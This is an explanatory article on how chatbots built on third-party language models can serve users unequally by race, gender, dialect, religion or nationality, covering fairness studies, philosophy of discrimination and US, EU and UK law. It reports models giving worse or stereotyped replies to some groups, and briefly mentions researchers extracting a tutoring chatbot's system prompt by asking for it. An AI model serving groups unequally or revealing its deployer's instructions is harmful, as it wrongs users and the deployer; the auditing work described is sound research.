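# Demographic discrimination by chatbots built on third-party language models

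## How a company builds a chatbot on another company's model

Many organizations, including shops, tutoring services and city governments, offer chatbots that write their replies with a language model another company trained. Such a chatbot can help some people better than others depending on their apparent race, gender, religion or nationality, even if no single reply looks wrong.

Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025), in *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*, tested Amazon's shopping assistant, then called Rufus, on a product page. When they asked "is this jacket machine washable?", it gave the fabric type and the care instructions. When they asked "this here jacket machine washable?", using the grammar of African American English, a variety of English spoken mainly by African Americans, it gave them links to other jackets. The researchers produced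 the second wording with a tool that rewrites standard English by the grammatical rules of a dialect, so no real shopper was affected. But a shopper who got that reply would probably assume the chatbot just worked badly, and rephrase the question or shop elsewhere.

Two companies usually share the work. The provider trains the language model and sells access to it, and the deployer puts the model inside its own chatbot and offers it to users. When something goes wrong, it is hard to tell from the screen which part of the system failed or which company was responsible for that part. Amazon is both a provider and a deployer. Rufus ran on Amazon's own model when the researchers tested it, but Amazon has since described a router that sends each question to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, Amazon's Nova models or a custom model, depending on the type of question. In May 2026 Amazon replaced Rufus with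 Alexa for Shopping, which replies in the search bar by default, whereas customers previously had to click an icon to start a chat, according to Bloomberg's *Amazon Puts Alexa Inside the Shopping Search Bar in AI Push* (2026).

### Why the same question gets different replies

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for every token that could come next, given all the text so far. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again until the reply is complete. If "yes" has a probability of 0.7 of being the first word and "no" has 0.3, about three replies in ten will start with "no", and the rest of each reply has to fit its first word.

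A setting called temperature controls how randomly the software picks each token. Even at zero, where it always takes the most probable token, the same question often gets different replies. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this to rounding. Computers keep only so many digits, so the order of an addition can change its result. For example, a computer that adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰ gets 0, but if it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. A server handles many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch, which depends on how busy the server is, changes the order in which the machine adds numbers. When two tokens are nearly tied, a rounding difference can determine which one is picked, and the rest of the reply can then differ too.

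Many deployers cannot set the temperature to zero. Anthropic returns an error when a request to its Claude Opus 4.7 or 4.8 models changes the temperature or either of two related settings. Version 1.0 of its Python toolkit, from August 2026, dropped all three settings, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*.

Bias is therefore a difference in how often each group gets a given kind of reply. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), a study of OpenAI's own ChatGPT, gives an example. A user asks for project ideas for "ECE", which can stand for early childhood education or for electrical and computer engineering. Suppose the model picks each meaning half the time, whoever is asking. If we pair one reply to a woman with one reply to a man, in 25% of pairs she gets education and he gets engineering, which looks like a stereotype. In another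 25%, she gets engineering and he gets education. The two outcomes are equally common because the user's gender has no effect on the reply.

If women instead get education 60% of the time and men 40%, the stereotyped pair turns up in 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of cases and the reverse pair in 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%. The difference of 20 percentage points equals the gap between the two groups' frequencies. This chatbot is biased and the first one was not, but both produce the same kinds of pair, and each reply is a reasonable answer to an ambiguous question, so a tester can distinguish them only by repeating the request many times. The result may also not hold for other wordings. When the researchers changed "5" to "some" in the real request behind this example, the difference between the names they had compared disappeared.

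Some chatbots vary much less. Rufus gave Harvey and colleagues the same reply whenever they repeated a prompt, so they asked each question only once. For a chatbot like this, the comparison is between failure rates across many questions. With real customers, results also vary with the person and the task. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) had people carry out retail tasks with a chatbot. It succeeded 50.6% of the time for white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of the time for Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (the dialect in the jacket example). Although the gap is large, a customer whose return went wrong could not have inferred it from the experience, because about half the tasks failed in the better-served group as well.

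### One message on its way through the system

Suppose a customer logs in to an online shop and asks its chatbot about a late refund. The deployer's software builds a longer text around the question and sends it to the model. That text contains all the information the model has about this particular customer.

Account data usually comes first. The shop deploying the chatbot already has the customer's name, delivery address and order history, and the model provider receives only the data the shop chooses to send. The customer normally cannot see what was sent. The amount can be considerable. Amazon, for example, tailors its assistant's answers to each customer's shopping activity, and it announced plans to add activity from Kindle, Prime Video and Audible.

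Memory is the store of facts that a chatbot keeps about a user and gives the model in later conversations. Amazon's examples include the ages of a customer's sons, a dog that sheds and a preference for organic food. Eloundou and colleagues report that the most common memory in ChatGPT was the user's name. The deployer usually controls this store. Developers who use Anthropic's memory tool, for instance, handle both storage and deletion themselves, according to Anthropic's *API and data retention*. Users can sometimes see what is stored. Amazon's customers can ask the assistant what shopping information it remembers about them and correct it.

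The system prompt is the deployer's standing instructions, which the model reads before the user's messages. It may set the chatbot's manner, list topics to decline, spell out the refund policy, or say what to do with personal details. When ChatGPT users filled in a profile of themselves, OpenAI told the model that the profile would be irrelevant to 99% of requests and that it should acknowledge the profile only when a request directly concerned it. The provider's servers process the system prompt, but customers do not normally see it, though a chatbot will sometimes reveal it. In October 2024, Harvey and colleagues got what looked like a realistic system prompt from Khanmigo, the tutoring chatbot of the education nonprofit Khan Academy, by asking for it.

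The deployer's software next adds retrieved documents to the text. It searches a collection such as a product catalogue, customer reviews or help articles, and pastes in the passages it finds so that the model can answer from them. The deployer chooses the collection and the search method. The customer may see a link to a source but rarely sees the full set of passages. This step matters for fairness because the search often starts from the customer's wording. If an unfamiliar phrasing brings up the wrong passages, even a very good model will give a bad answer. An outsider cannot tell whether the links to other jackets came from a failure in this step or from the model.

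The text then reaches the model, which the provider controls. The provider chose the training data and methods, and it decides how long the model stays on sale. When Anthropic retired Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2026, every request to it on Anthropic's own service began to return an error. A deployer that had tested its chatbot on that model had to move to another one, and the old test results were of little use in predicting how the chatbot would behave on the new model.

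How much of the conversations the provider can see varies. By default, Anthropic does not keep the content of requests and replies sent through its developer service. However, its most capable models require retention for at least 30 days, and it may keep conversations for up to two years if its safety systems flag them. When a deployer uses those most capable models through Amazon's or Google's cloud, the retained data stays in the cloud company's environment. A provider may therefore have very little text to check for unequal treatment. Even when it keeps the text, it would seldom have the customer's account record or know whether a refund arrived.

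Safety filters check the customer's message, the model's reply or both. Deployers can add their own filters to the provider's, which they may not be able to opt out of. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, real-time classifiers (programs that sort text into harmful and acceptable) apply to all traffic on the company's most capable models, even for business customers exempt from data retention. The customer sees at most a refusal, and usually cannot tell whether it came from the model or a filter.

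Finally, the deployer's software displays the reply, perhaps with product links, and carries out any action, such as a cancellation. The deployer can log everything its software sends and receives, so it is best placed to compare customers with one another, but it often has no record of their race or religion. Each customer knows their own race and religion but sees only one conversation.

This division of control bears on which company owes the customer a legal duty. It also limits what a test can show. Harvey and colleagues separate audits of a model, which examine the language model by itself, from audits of an application, which examine the finished chatbot. An audit of the model alone cannot establish whether the chatbot discriminates, because the shop's memory, instructions and search may introduce bias, or may fix or worsen bias already in the model.

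### Writing a CV and screening CVs

First-person fairness is fairness toward the person talking to the chatbot. A chatbot is fair in this sense if it helps a woman write her CV as well as it would help a man with the same work history. Third-person fairness is fairness toward people whom a system judges for someone else, such as job applicants when an employer gives a model two hundred CVs and asks for the best ten.

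Research on algorithmic fairness developed mostly around decisions that institutions make about people, such as hiring, loans and criminal sentencing. Its tests are hard to apply to a chatbot that helps a woman write her CV. A screening tool accepts or rejects each applicant, so an auditor can count how many women and how many men it selects. Help with a CV is a page of prose, and the auditor has nothing to count until someone decides what makes one draft worse than another. A draft can also be different without being worse. Eloundou and colleagues found that stories ChatGPT wrote for users with female-sounding names had female main characters slightly more often, which some users may like and others may not.

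In screening, the identity cue, meaning whatever signals the person's group, is in the document being judged, while in a chat it can come from the chatbot's memory, the user's account or the way the user writes. A model that treats CVs the same whatever name is on them could still give worse help to someone who writes in a dialect, and the screening test would not detect this.

Results from one setting, such as evaluating applicants, also do not predict results in another, such as giving advice. Eloundou and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Tamkin and others in which a language model's decisions favoured women by roughly 34%. That does not show that women get better career advice from the same model. They also cite work by Morehouse and others, which found that GPT-4 had stereotyped associations but that these had little effect when it evaluated cover letters. Such a model would do well on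 a screening test but could still produce stories or advice that reflect those stereotypes.

The line between first-person fairness, which concerns the user, and third-person fairness, which concerns other people affected by the user's request, is not always clear. A user who asks for help with a colleague's reference letter is owed good service, but the colleague also has a stake in the result. When a shop's chatbot handles a customer's return, the case is first-person, but its outcome can still be counted. Seshadri and colleagues scored a task as a success only if the shop's database ended up in exactly the right state and the replies contained all the information the customer needed. First-person fairness may therefore be easier to measure in a narrow customer-service chatbot than in a general assistant.

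A chatbot can treat users unequally in several ways. It may make more errors for one group, as it did with the jacket. *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (2026) warns that misreading the dialect in customer service can restrict people's access to services. The chatbot may also leave more of a group's tasks unfinished, refuse more of their requests, or keep asking them to explain what they mean. These are all quality-of-service gaps, differences between groups in how well the chatbot does what the user asked.

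A chatbot's tone can differ between users even when the content is right. Harvey and colleagues describe a study in which native speakers found more condescension and stereotyping in replies to less prestigious dialects of English. The advice can also differ. A chatbot might tell a user named Mary about nursing and a user named John about becoming a doctor, in replies that are both polite and accurate. OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* (2024) put the rate of harmful stereotypes linked to users' names at around 0.1% of cases and added that individual users were unlikely to notice the differences.

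## When a different answer is discrimination

Two students, Fatima and Daniel, make the same mistake in an algebra problem and ask a tutoring chatbot what went wrong. Fatima gets a shorter explanation. The two replies alone do not show whether she has grounds for complaint.

The difference between these two replies may be due to chance, and she might get the longer version if she asked again. If students with names like hers get shorter explanations on average over thousands of conversations, there is a disparity between groups. That is a stronger finding, but it still needs an explanation. Perhaps students named Daniel tend to ask about harder problems, which take longer to explain.

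Now suppose Fatima told the chatbot last week that she prefers short explanations with one worked example. The short reply is then personalisation she has reason to want, because it responds to something relevant to her request and serves her aims. A rough test is whether she would still want the reply if she knew what had caused it. Users can rarely apply this test. *Stereotype or Personalization?* (Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues, 2024) found that popular chatbots made racially stereotypical recommendations whether users stated their race or only hinted at it, and that the replies obscured the influence of race.

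The remaining possibility is wrongful discrimination. In that case, Fatima's name makes the model more likely to write a simplified explanation she never asked for, so she learns less algebra than Daniel.

### Disadvantage because of a trait

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Discrimination* starts from a generic definition of discrimination as disadvantaging people because of a trait they have. The definition is morally neutral, so a state that refuses driving licences to fifteen-year-olds discriminates by age, even though few people object.

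Philosophers disagree about what it means to treat someone worse "because of" a trait. On one view, the trait has to be among the discriminator's reasons. On another, it only has to be a cause of the person faring worse. The causal view is easier to apply to a chatbot, since it doesn't require settling whether a language model has reasons. The usual test is whether the person would have fared better without the trait, with everything else the same. We can try this on a chatbot by sending the same message again under another name, whereas with a human decision-maker we have to imagine the answer.

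Even then, the tester has to decide what "everything else" includes. The philosopher Lily Hu argues that in making this choice, the tester can already assume an answer to the question. Suppose a woman writes that she and her husband want to buy a house. To test for gender bias, a tester rewrites the message as if a man had sent it. If the word "husband" stays, the comparison is with a gay man. If it becomes "wife", the spouse's gender has changed too. A chatbot that served straight men better than everyone else would pass the first version of the test and fail the second.

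On some accounts, discrimination is wrong because it does harm. On others, it is wrong because it is disrespectful, meaning that the discriminator gives someone's interests too little weight. The legal scholar Deborah Hellman (2008), in *When is Discrimination Wrong?*, argues that drawing distinctions among people is wrong when it demeans any of them. Her examples include a law that sends Black passengers to the back of the bus and the approval of a drug for Black heart failure patients. Both sort people by race, so the sorting alone cannot be what makes the bus law wrong.

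Hellman's account applies particularly well to condescension. A correct reply can still be condescending to a woman, and on this account it demeans her whatever anyone intended and whether or not she feels hurt. Critics respond with the case of a tourist who utters a slur without knowing what it means. If the slur hurts nobody and the tourist was not careless, it is hard to say what was wrong. A language model looks a lot like the tourist, but the company that runs it does not, because it can read the replies and find out how people understand them.

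### The argument, premise by premise

The case against unequal help does not require choosing among these accounts. It goes roughly like this:

1. A company that offers a chatbot owes equally good help to users who are alike in everything that matters to their request.
2. The identity cue, such as a name or a dialect, does not matter to this request.
3. Because of the cue, the user got a worse reply, or one that left out options worth having.
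4. So the company wronged the user.

The first premise requires equally good help, which may take different words. This answers the objection that people often want help that fits them. A Black woman who asks how to care for her hair probably does not want the answer a white man would get. Hair type matters to the request, so these two users are not alike in the relevant way.

The premise does rule out guessing people's wishes from their group and serving them worse as a result. Such guesses are more likely to fail people who differ from what others expect of their group. *PERSONAMEM-V2* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) simulated 1,000 users who revealed their preferences indirectly over long conversations, and tested whether OpenAI models, including GPT-5, inferred those preferences. The models succeeded 48.9% of the time when a preference fitted a stereotype about the user, 41.6% when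 it was neutral and 33.0% when it went against the stereotype.

A trait can be useful and still be an unacceptable basis for a decision. This answers the objection that the second premise throws away information. If customers with a certain kind of name buy a product twice as often as others, a shop that ignores this will make worse recommendations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a restaurant owner with racist customers, who would lose business by hiring people of a certain race. Refusing to hire them is still discrimination, even though race is relevant to the owner's goal.

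A chatbot can also simply ask the user, a practical reply that works better for chatbots than for, say, insurers. One question about diet takes a few seconds and reveals more than a surname does. The objection is right in some cases, though. Sometimes the user needs a fact about the group, as with some medical risks. The second premise is then false, and the argument does not apply.

As for the third premise, the difference may be tiny. Nobody would complain about one explanation that was two sentences too short. Some philosophers, including Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen and Richard Arneson, argue that the harm of discrimination comes from many small acts adding up across society. Critics reply that one person's share is so small that stopping would change nothing, so it is hard to blame anyone. This criticism is much weaker for a chatbot, because one company produces all the small acts and can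 stop them together. At the 0.1% rate of harmful stereotypes that OpenAI reported, a chatbot with a million conversations a day would produce a thousand replies containing them.

Some differences will be too small to matter even when added up. If a chatbot uses slightly more exclamation marks with women, the difference is probably not worth addressing.

### How a pattern can be wrong when no reply is

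A teacher who rounds borderline marks up for boys and down for girls can defend each mark, since a 69.5 can reasonably become a 69 or a 70. The rounding is unfair because it depends on the child's sex, and a parent who sees only one child's paper cannot detect that.

Advice from a chatbot can work the same way. *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* (Born, Curhan and Bowles, 2026) found that models leaned towards advising women to negotiate for flexible hours and men for shares in the company, although the candidates had expressed no preferences. Both are sensible things for someone starting a job to ask for, so a reviewer who checked these replies one at a time would have little reason to reject any of them.

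It may even be impossible to say which users the pattern affected. The chatbot that gives project ideas in education, rather than engineering, to 60% of women and 40% of men would still have given education projects to about 40 of every 100 women if it had treated them as it treats men. About 20 more got education projects because of their gender, but nobody can say which 20. All 100 had a lower chance of getting engineering projects than men did, including the women who got them.

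### Should a fair chatbot be blind to group?

If identity so rarely matters, the simplest policy is to make the chatbot ignore it. Most research has leaned this way. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan et al., 2025) reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 assumed a fair model would ignore group differences. Whether a chatbot ignores identity is easy to test, because the tester only has to swap the group and see if the answer changes, without deciding which differences are legitimate.

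Some correct answers depend on a person's demographic group. The military draft in the United States applies to men but not women. An American shop that bans headwear can refuse to let a job applicant wear a baseball cap, but the law requires it to reasonably accommodate religious practice, such as wearing a hijab.

Wang and colleagues wrote 16,000 multiple-choice questions, half of which call for a distinction between two groups and half for treating them alike. Their "difference awareness" score is the share of the distinction questions on which a model picks the right group. A model could do well by drawing distinctions everywhere, so they added a "contextual awareness" score. To calculate it, they divide the number of correct distinctions by the total of correct distinctions and distinctions drawn where the groups should have been treated alike. Suppose a model gets 800 of 1,000 distinction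 questions right, but also singles out a group in 400 of the questions that call for equal treatment. It scores 0.8 for difference awareness and 800/1,200, or about 0.67, for contextual awareness.

Two of the models tested in 2024, Gemma-2 9b and GPT-4o, scored at least 0.95 on established fairness benchmarks but seldom above 0.75 on the new questions. Instructions to be unbiased usually lowered difference awareness further. After such an instruction, a model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation would deny it. Instructions to give group differences more weight raised difference awareness but lowered contextual awareness. So a deployer that writes "treat all groups identically" into its system prompt may cause its chatbot to get facts wrong.

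Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, argue that models can recognise relevant differences between groups but fall back on equal treatment because it is the easier answer. They had ten models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, decide whether demographic group mattered to a question before answering it. This gave the best difference awareness score in 28 of 40 combinations of model and question set, but the added step had its own biases. Exactly half the questions in each set called for a distinction between groups. Llama-3-8B judged that at least 98.9% did, while GPT-5.6 Luna judged that between about 11% and 97% did, depending on the set.

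Training can also help. *DART* (2026) describes a method that raised accuracy on such questions from 39.0% to 68.8%. During training, however, more accurate answers sometimes came with more harmful explanations, which took a separate round of training to repair.

Much of this dispute has little bearing on a chatbot's users, because the questions from Wang and colleagues test what a model knows or judges about groups, not how it treats the person asking. If a man and a woman both ask who is subject to the draft, they should get the same answer, and that answer should mention sex. A chatbot can know about group differences and still help everyone equally well. The two issues overlap mainly when users ask about their own situation, as in "could I be drafted?"

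For requests like that, someone has to decide when the user's group matters. In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) assembled 2,582 pairs of requests that differed only in whether they described a Black or a white person, or a woman or a man. A language model sorted the pairs into three classes under a policy the researchers had developed with domain experts. In 1,737 pairs, such as requests for cooking instructions, both requests should get the same advice in the same tone, though the wording may vary. In 379, the answers should differ, as when someone asks for notable female or male filmmakers. In the other 466, such as requests for advice before a blind date, either approach is acceptable.

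A label saying that an answer should differ had to cite the specific content that would change. This seems a good rule for deployers too. They would ignore the user's group by default and make an exception only when someone can name the fact that changes the answer. The researchers call their labels contestable, but their results suggest that a model can learn to be selective. A small model trained to be consistent only where the group was irrelevant kept the quality of its answers where the group was relevant, while ordinary training lowered it.

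### Hard cases

A user asks whether it is safe to take isotretinoin, an acne drug that can cause severe birth defects. The user's sex matters only because it affects whether they could become pregnant. A name or stated gender is a rough guide to that, since some transgender men can become pregnant and a woman of seventy cannot. The chatbot should either give everyone the warning or ask whether the user could become pregnant. Most health questions do not raise this issue. Of the 1,144 pairs that Demir and colleagues drew from a set of health conversations, 881 called for the same answer and 87 for different ones. Where sex does matter, the answers should differ only in the relevant facts. Demir and colleagues penalise replies that offer women more reassurance and men more technical detail.

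Visa rules depend on nationality, so two travellers who ask the same question may need different answers. The risk is that a chatbot will guess a traveller's nationality. If it assumes from his name that Arjun Patel, a British citizen, holds an Indian passport, he may pay for a visa he does not need. A traveller who does hold an Indian passport should still get as complete an answer as anyone else, without a lecture about overstaying.

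Ahmed asks for holiday recipes in December and gets a list of dishes for Eid. He may be delighted, or he may be an atheist who roasts a ham every year. Even if 60% of users with Muslim names would like the list, the other 40% would have to explain themselves before getting what Daniel got at once. If Ahmed had mentioned that he keeps halal, leaving out the ham would just be good service. Jiang and colleagues likewise say that a chatbot should remember what users have shared but should not rely on assumptions drawn from their demographics alone. A list that mixes Eid dishes with others does little harm, but the chatbot wrongs Ahmed when it drops options without telling him.

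Suppose a woman asks a chatbot what salary to request, and it suggests less than it would to a man because women in that job earn less on average. The lower figure might accurately predict her pay, but she asked what to request, and her gender does not change what the work is worth. If women's pay is low partly because employers discriminated in the past, a target based on that pay extends the effect of that discrimination. Hellman calls this compounding injustice, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. One possible defense of the lower figure is that some employers react badly when women ask for more. If that is the concern, the chatbot should give her the same figure as a man, tell her about the risk, and let her decide.

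It is harder to judge a chatbot that replies in African American English when a customer writes in it. People often adapt to each other's speech, and some customers may find the reply friendly. Others will hear a company's software imitating Black speech, a practice with a long history as mockery. On Hellman's account, that history matters whatever the deployer intended. Demir and colleagues would also mark down a reply whose formality followed a racial stereotype. It is safer to match how brief or casual the customer is, but not to imitate the dialect unless the customer asks for it. The customer should get the same information whatever the style.

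In the last case, the chatbot gives everyone the same reply, which tells customers to confirm their identity by entering a first name and a surname as printed on their passport. Some people, including many Indonesians, have only one name and cannot complete this step. A test that swapped the customer's nationality would not detect the problem, because the replies would be identical. The first premise requires equally good help, which customers with only one name do not get.

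Philosophers disagree about whether to call this discrimination. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a similar case, in which an employer fires everyone under 5 feet 10 inches and so dismisses more women than men. If "because of" is read causally, the employer discriminates against women. Benjamin Eidelson objects that this reading makes the term too broad, since even a failure to increase school funding would count as discrimination if it hurt disadvantaged groups most. Sophia Moreau sees such cases as a kind of negligence, in which someone fails to give equal weight to the interests of the people affected. A deployer that keeps hearing from customers with one name and leaves the instruction unchanged would fit her description.

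## Who is answerable in law

Many legal systems would consider a chatbot that insists on a surname under the heading of indirect discrimination, though philosophers may disagree about whether it discriminates against Indonesians who have none. Indirect discrimination, which US lawyers call disparate impact, means applying one rule to everyone when it puts a group at a particular disadvantage and the organisation cannot justify it. Direct discrimination, or disparate treatment, means treating someone worse because of a protected trait such as race or sex. EU law accepts a justification for indirect discrimination if the rule serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. The US test is similar. According to the law firm Baker Donelson, a lender's practice must be necessary to achieve legitimate business interests, and there must be no less discriminatory alternative. An airline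 has a good reason to want names as they appear on passports, but it would struggle to defend a chatbot that refuses to continue without a surname, because it could let customers leave that field blank.

### Reacting to a name, failing on a dialect

Suppose a letting agency's chatbot gives Daniel fuller answers than Fatima, and the gap remains when a tester changes only the name. In Britain this is probably direct discrimination, even if nobody at the agency wanted it. In the leading case, *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990), a council let people of pensionable age swim free. Women then reached that age at 60 and men at 65, so a 61-year-old man had to pay while his wife, also 61, did not. The council only meant to help pensioners, but the House of Lords ruled that it had discriminated because the man would have swum free if he had been a woman. Except for age, British law generally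 allows no justification for direct discrimination, so the agency could not argue in its defence that a better chatbot costs more.

A discrimination claim may still succeed when the chatbot responded to a customer's name, which is only a sign of ethnicity. In the *CHEZ* case of 2015, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a Bulgarian electricity company that put its meters at least six metres up in a mostly Roma district and within easy reach elsewhere. The court said this would be direct discrimination if the residents' ethnicity was the reason, and that a local shopkeeper who was not Roma could also complain. A customer whom a chatbot wrongly treated as an Arab could make a similar argument.

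American claimants face a harder task, because disparate treatment generally requires intent, and US courts have not settled whose intent counts when software treats customers differently because of their names. A claimant could argue that a company should answer for its chatbot just as a shop answers for a salesclerk who is curt with Black customers, whatever head office wants. The company would reply that a language model has no intentions and that no employee chose the pattern. It could cite *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979), in which the Supreme Court upheld a hiring preference for veterans although legislators knew it would mostly benefit men. The Court required proof that legislators had acted because of the harm to women, not merely in spite of it. That reasoning helps a company that knows its chatbot struggles with a dialect. It helps less when the name itself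 changes the answer, because the chatbot is then sorting customers by something close to race.

The failure of Amazon's assistant to understand the jacket question looks more like indirect discrimination, because the chatbot handles everyone's wording by the same process, which works worse for African American English. British law helps the claimant here. In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), older civil servants and those from ethnic minorities had passed a promotion test less often than others, and nobody knew why. The UK Supreme Court ruled that they did not have to explain the gap. A US claimant generally has to identify the specific practice that causes the gap, which a customer can rarely do from outside the system. But in employment cases, at least, a court can treat a process as a single practice if its parts cannot be separated.

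A claimant also needs evidence about other customers. Under EU and British law, facts that suggest discrimination shift the burden of proof to the company. In the *Danfoss* case of 1989, the Court of Justice held that if employees cannot understand how a pay system works, and women earn less on average, the employer must prove that the system is fair. A chatbot is at least as opaque as that pay system. But the customer would first need the average outcomes for different groups of customers, and usually only the deployer could produce them.

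### Which conversations the law covers

Discrimination laws apply only to certain kinds of dealings, and each has its own list of protected groups. All the laws below cover race except Directive 2004/113, which covers only sex.

| Law | Conversations it covers | Sex | Religion | Nationality | Indirect discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Fair Housing Act | Renting, buying or financing a home | Yes | Yes | National origin only | Yes, under a 2015 Supreme Court ruling |
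| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Credit | Yes | Yes | National origin only | Disputed |
| US Title VII | Employment | Yes | Yes | National origin only | Yes |
| US Section 1981 | Making and carrying out contracts | No | No | Courts disagree | No |
| US Title II | Hotels, restaurants, petrol stations, entertainment venues | No | Yes | National origin only | Unsettled |
| California's Unruh Act | Businesses of every kind | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly no |
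| EU Directive 2000/43 | Work, education, housing, goods and services | No | No | No | Yes |
| EU Directive 2004/113 | Goods and services, except education, media and advertising | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| UK Equality Act 2010 | Work, education, housing, services | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The largest gap in US federal law is in its coverage of ordinary shopping. Title II of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the public accommodation law, leaves out most shops, and several courts have confined it to physical places. Section 1981, which dates from 1866, does apply to shops, but it protects the right to make a contract. Courts therefore usually require proof that the shop blocked a purchase, and the customer must show that the shop would not have done so but for race. The shopper who got links to other jackets probably has no federal claim, because she could still have bought the one she was looking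 at.

California's Unruh Act requires every business to provide "full and equal" services, with damages of at least $4,000 per violation. Even small differences in treatment can count, and in 1985 the state's supreme court applied the Act to car-wash discounts for women. In *Liapes v. Facebook* (2023), a state appeals court let a woman sue over tools that allowed advertisers to steer insurance adverts away from women and older people. But outside disability cases, the Act requires intentional discrimination, so it is much more useful against a chatbot that treats users differently because of their names than against one that works poorly with a dialect.

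US law is stricter about housing and credit, where it can apply to what a chatbot says. The Fair Housing Act, for instance, bans statements that indicate a racial preference. Lenders must not discourage people from applying for credit because of characteristics such as race, and a federal appeals court held in 2024 that this protection extends to prospective applicants. The ruling matters for a bank's chatbot, which mostly talks to people before they apply. However, a 2026 federal rule has narrowed the ban on discouragement, according to the legal news service Mondaq. Title VII applies to employers, employment agencies and unions, so it would cover an employer's recruitment chatbot but not a general-purpose chatbot that suggests lower salaries to women.

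The UK Equality Act, most of which applies in England, Wales and Scotland, comes closest to covering a quality-of-service gap. It binds anyone who provides a service to the public, paid or free, and treats providing a lower-quality service than usual as a form of refusal. The two EU directives also cover services, but their rules on sex discrimination exclude education, so if a tutoring chatbot gave girls simpler explanations than boys, a claimant would have to look to national law.

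The law protects religion less consistently than race. The EU bans religious discrimination at work, but a 2008 proposal to extend the ban to goods and services stalled for years among the member states. Some countries have gone further on their own. German law, for example, covers religion in everyday consumer transactions. In the US, Section 1981 does not cover religion, but in 1987 the Supreme Court allowed Arab and Jewish claimants to use it as members of ethnic groups. If a shop's chatbot refused to sell to Ahmed, he might therefore have a claim under Section 1981 as an Arab but not as a Muslim.

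Most US anti-discrimination statutes cover "national origin", which means the country that a person or their ancestors came from. The Supreme Court held in 1973 that Title VII does not ban discrimination by citizenship. British law counts nationality as part of race, so it is unlawful for a chatbot to be less helpful to customers because they hold Polish passports. The EU's Directive 2000/43 expressly excludes nationality, but separate EU rules limit how online traders may vary access and sale terms by an EU customer's nationality or place of residence.

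### Federal enforcement since April 2025

In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible" (Executive Order 14281). Baker Donelson point out that an executive order generally does not change the law, and courts ultimately decide what each statute allows. But agencies can change their own rules and have done so.

In December 2025, the Justice Department repealed the disparate-impact provisions in its rules under Title VI, which bans discrimination by race, colour or national origin in programmes that receive federal money. Those provisions had stood for more than 50 years, according to Cooley's *DOJ Ends Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VI, Narrowing Civil Rights Enforcement*. The health department has since done the same, LeadingAge reports. Private individuals have been unable to sue for disparate impact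 under Title VI since 2001, so only the agencies could act. Nobody can now bring a Title VI case if a hospital's chatbot fails more often on African American English without anyone having intended it.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed disparate impact from its credit rules, effective 21 July 2026. It is unclear whether courts will agree with the bureau's reading of the statute, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*. The housing department proposed in January 2026 to drop all its disparate-impact rules, according to the National Apartment Association's *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability*. Even without those rules, renters could rely on the Supreme Court's 2015 ruling, and job applicants can rely on Title VII, which Congress amended in 1991 to include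 disparate impact.

States have partly filled the gap. New Jersey adopted its own disparate-impact rules in 2025, and Massachusetts settled with a student lender partly over AI models that could harm Black, Hispanic and non-citizen applicants. The law firm Steptoe concludes that the risk for lenders has moved from federal supervision to state enforcement and private lawsuits. That seems right for credit, housing and jobs, but state action does much less for shoppers, who already had little federal protection.

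### What the new AI laws add

In 2024 Colorado became the first US state to pass a broad law against algorithmic discrimination, but the law never took effect. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block it, and the Justice Department joined the case, arguing that forcing companies to prevent unintended disparate impact violates the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. In May 2026 the state replaced the law with a narrower one that drops the duties to manage risks and assess impacts (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026).

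The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* takes effect on 1 January 2027. It applies when software materially influences a decision about someone's housing, job, credit, insurance, education, health care or essential public services. The deployer must tell people beforehand that it uses such software. If the decision goes against them, the deployer must explain the software's role within thirty days and, where commercially reasonable, offer a human review.

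The law does not cover an ordinary shop's chatbot, because shopping is not among the listed decisions and the law expressly excludes customer service triage and product recommendations. It also excludes chatbots that only give information, recommendations or answers, provided that nobody configures, markets or intends them for use in a listed decision and a use policy forbids such use. This exclusion could cover a letting agency's chatbot that answers questions about parking, but not one that turns applicants away.

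Enforcement may start late. An April 2026 order in the xAI case (U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado, 2026) bars the state's attorney general from acting on violations that occur before a ruling on xAI's next motion or within 14 days after it. The order also covers the replacement law. The attorney general has also promised to focus on "egregious and intentional violations". In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objects on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that such a promise is not binding.

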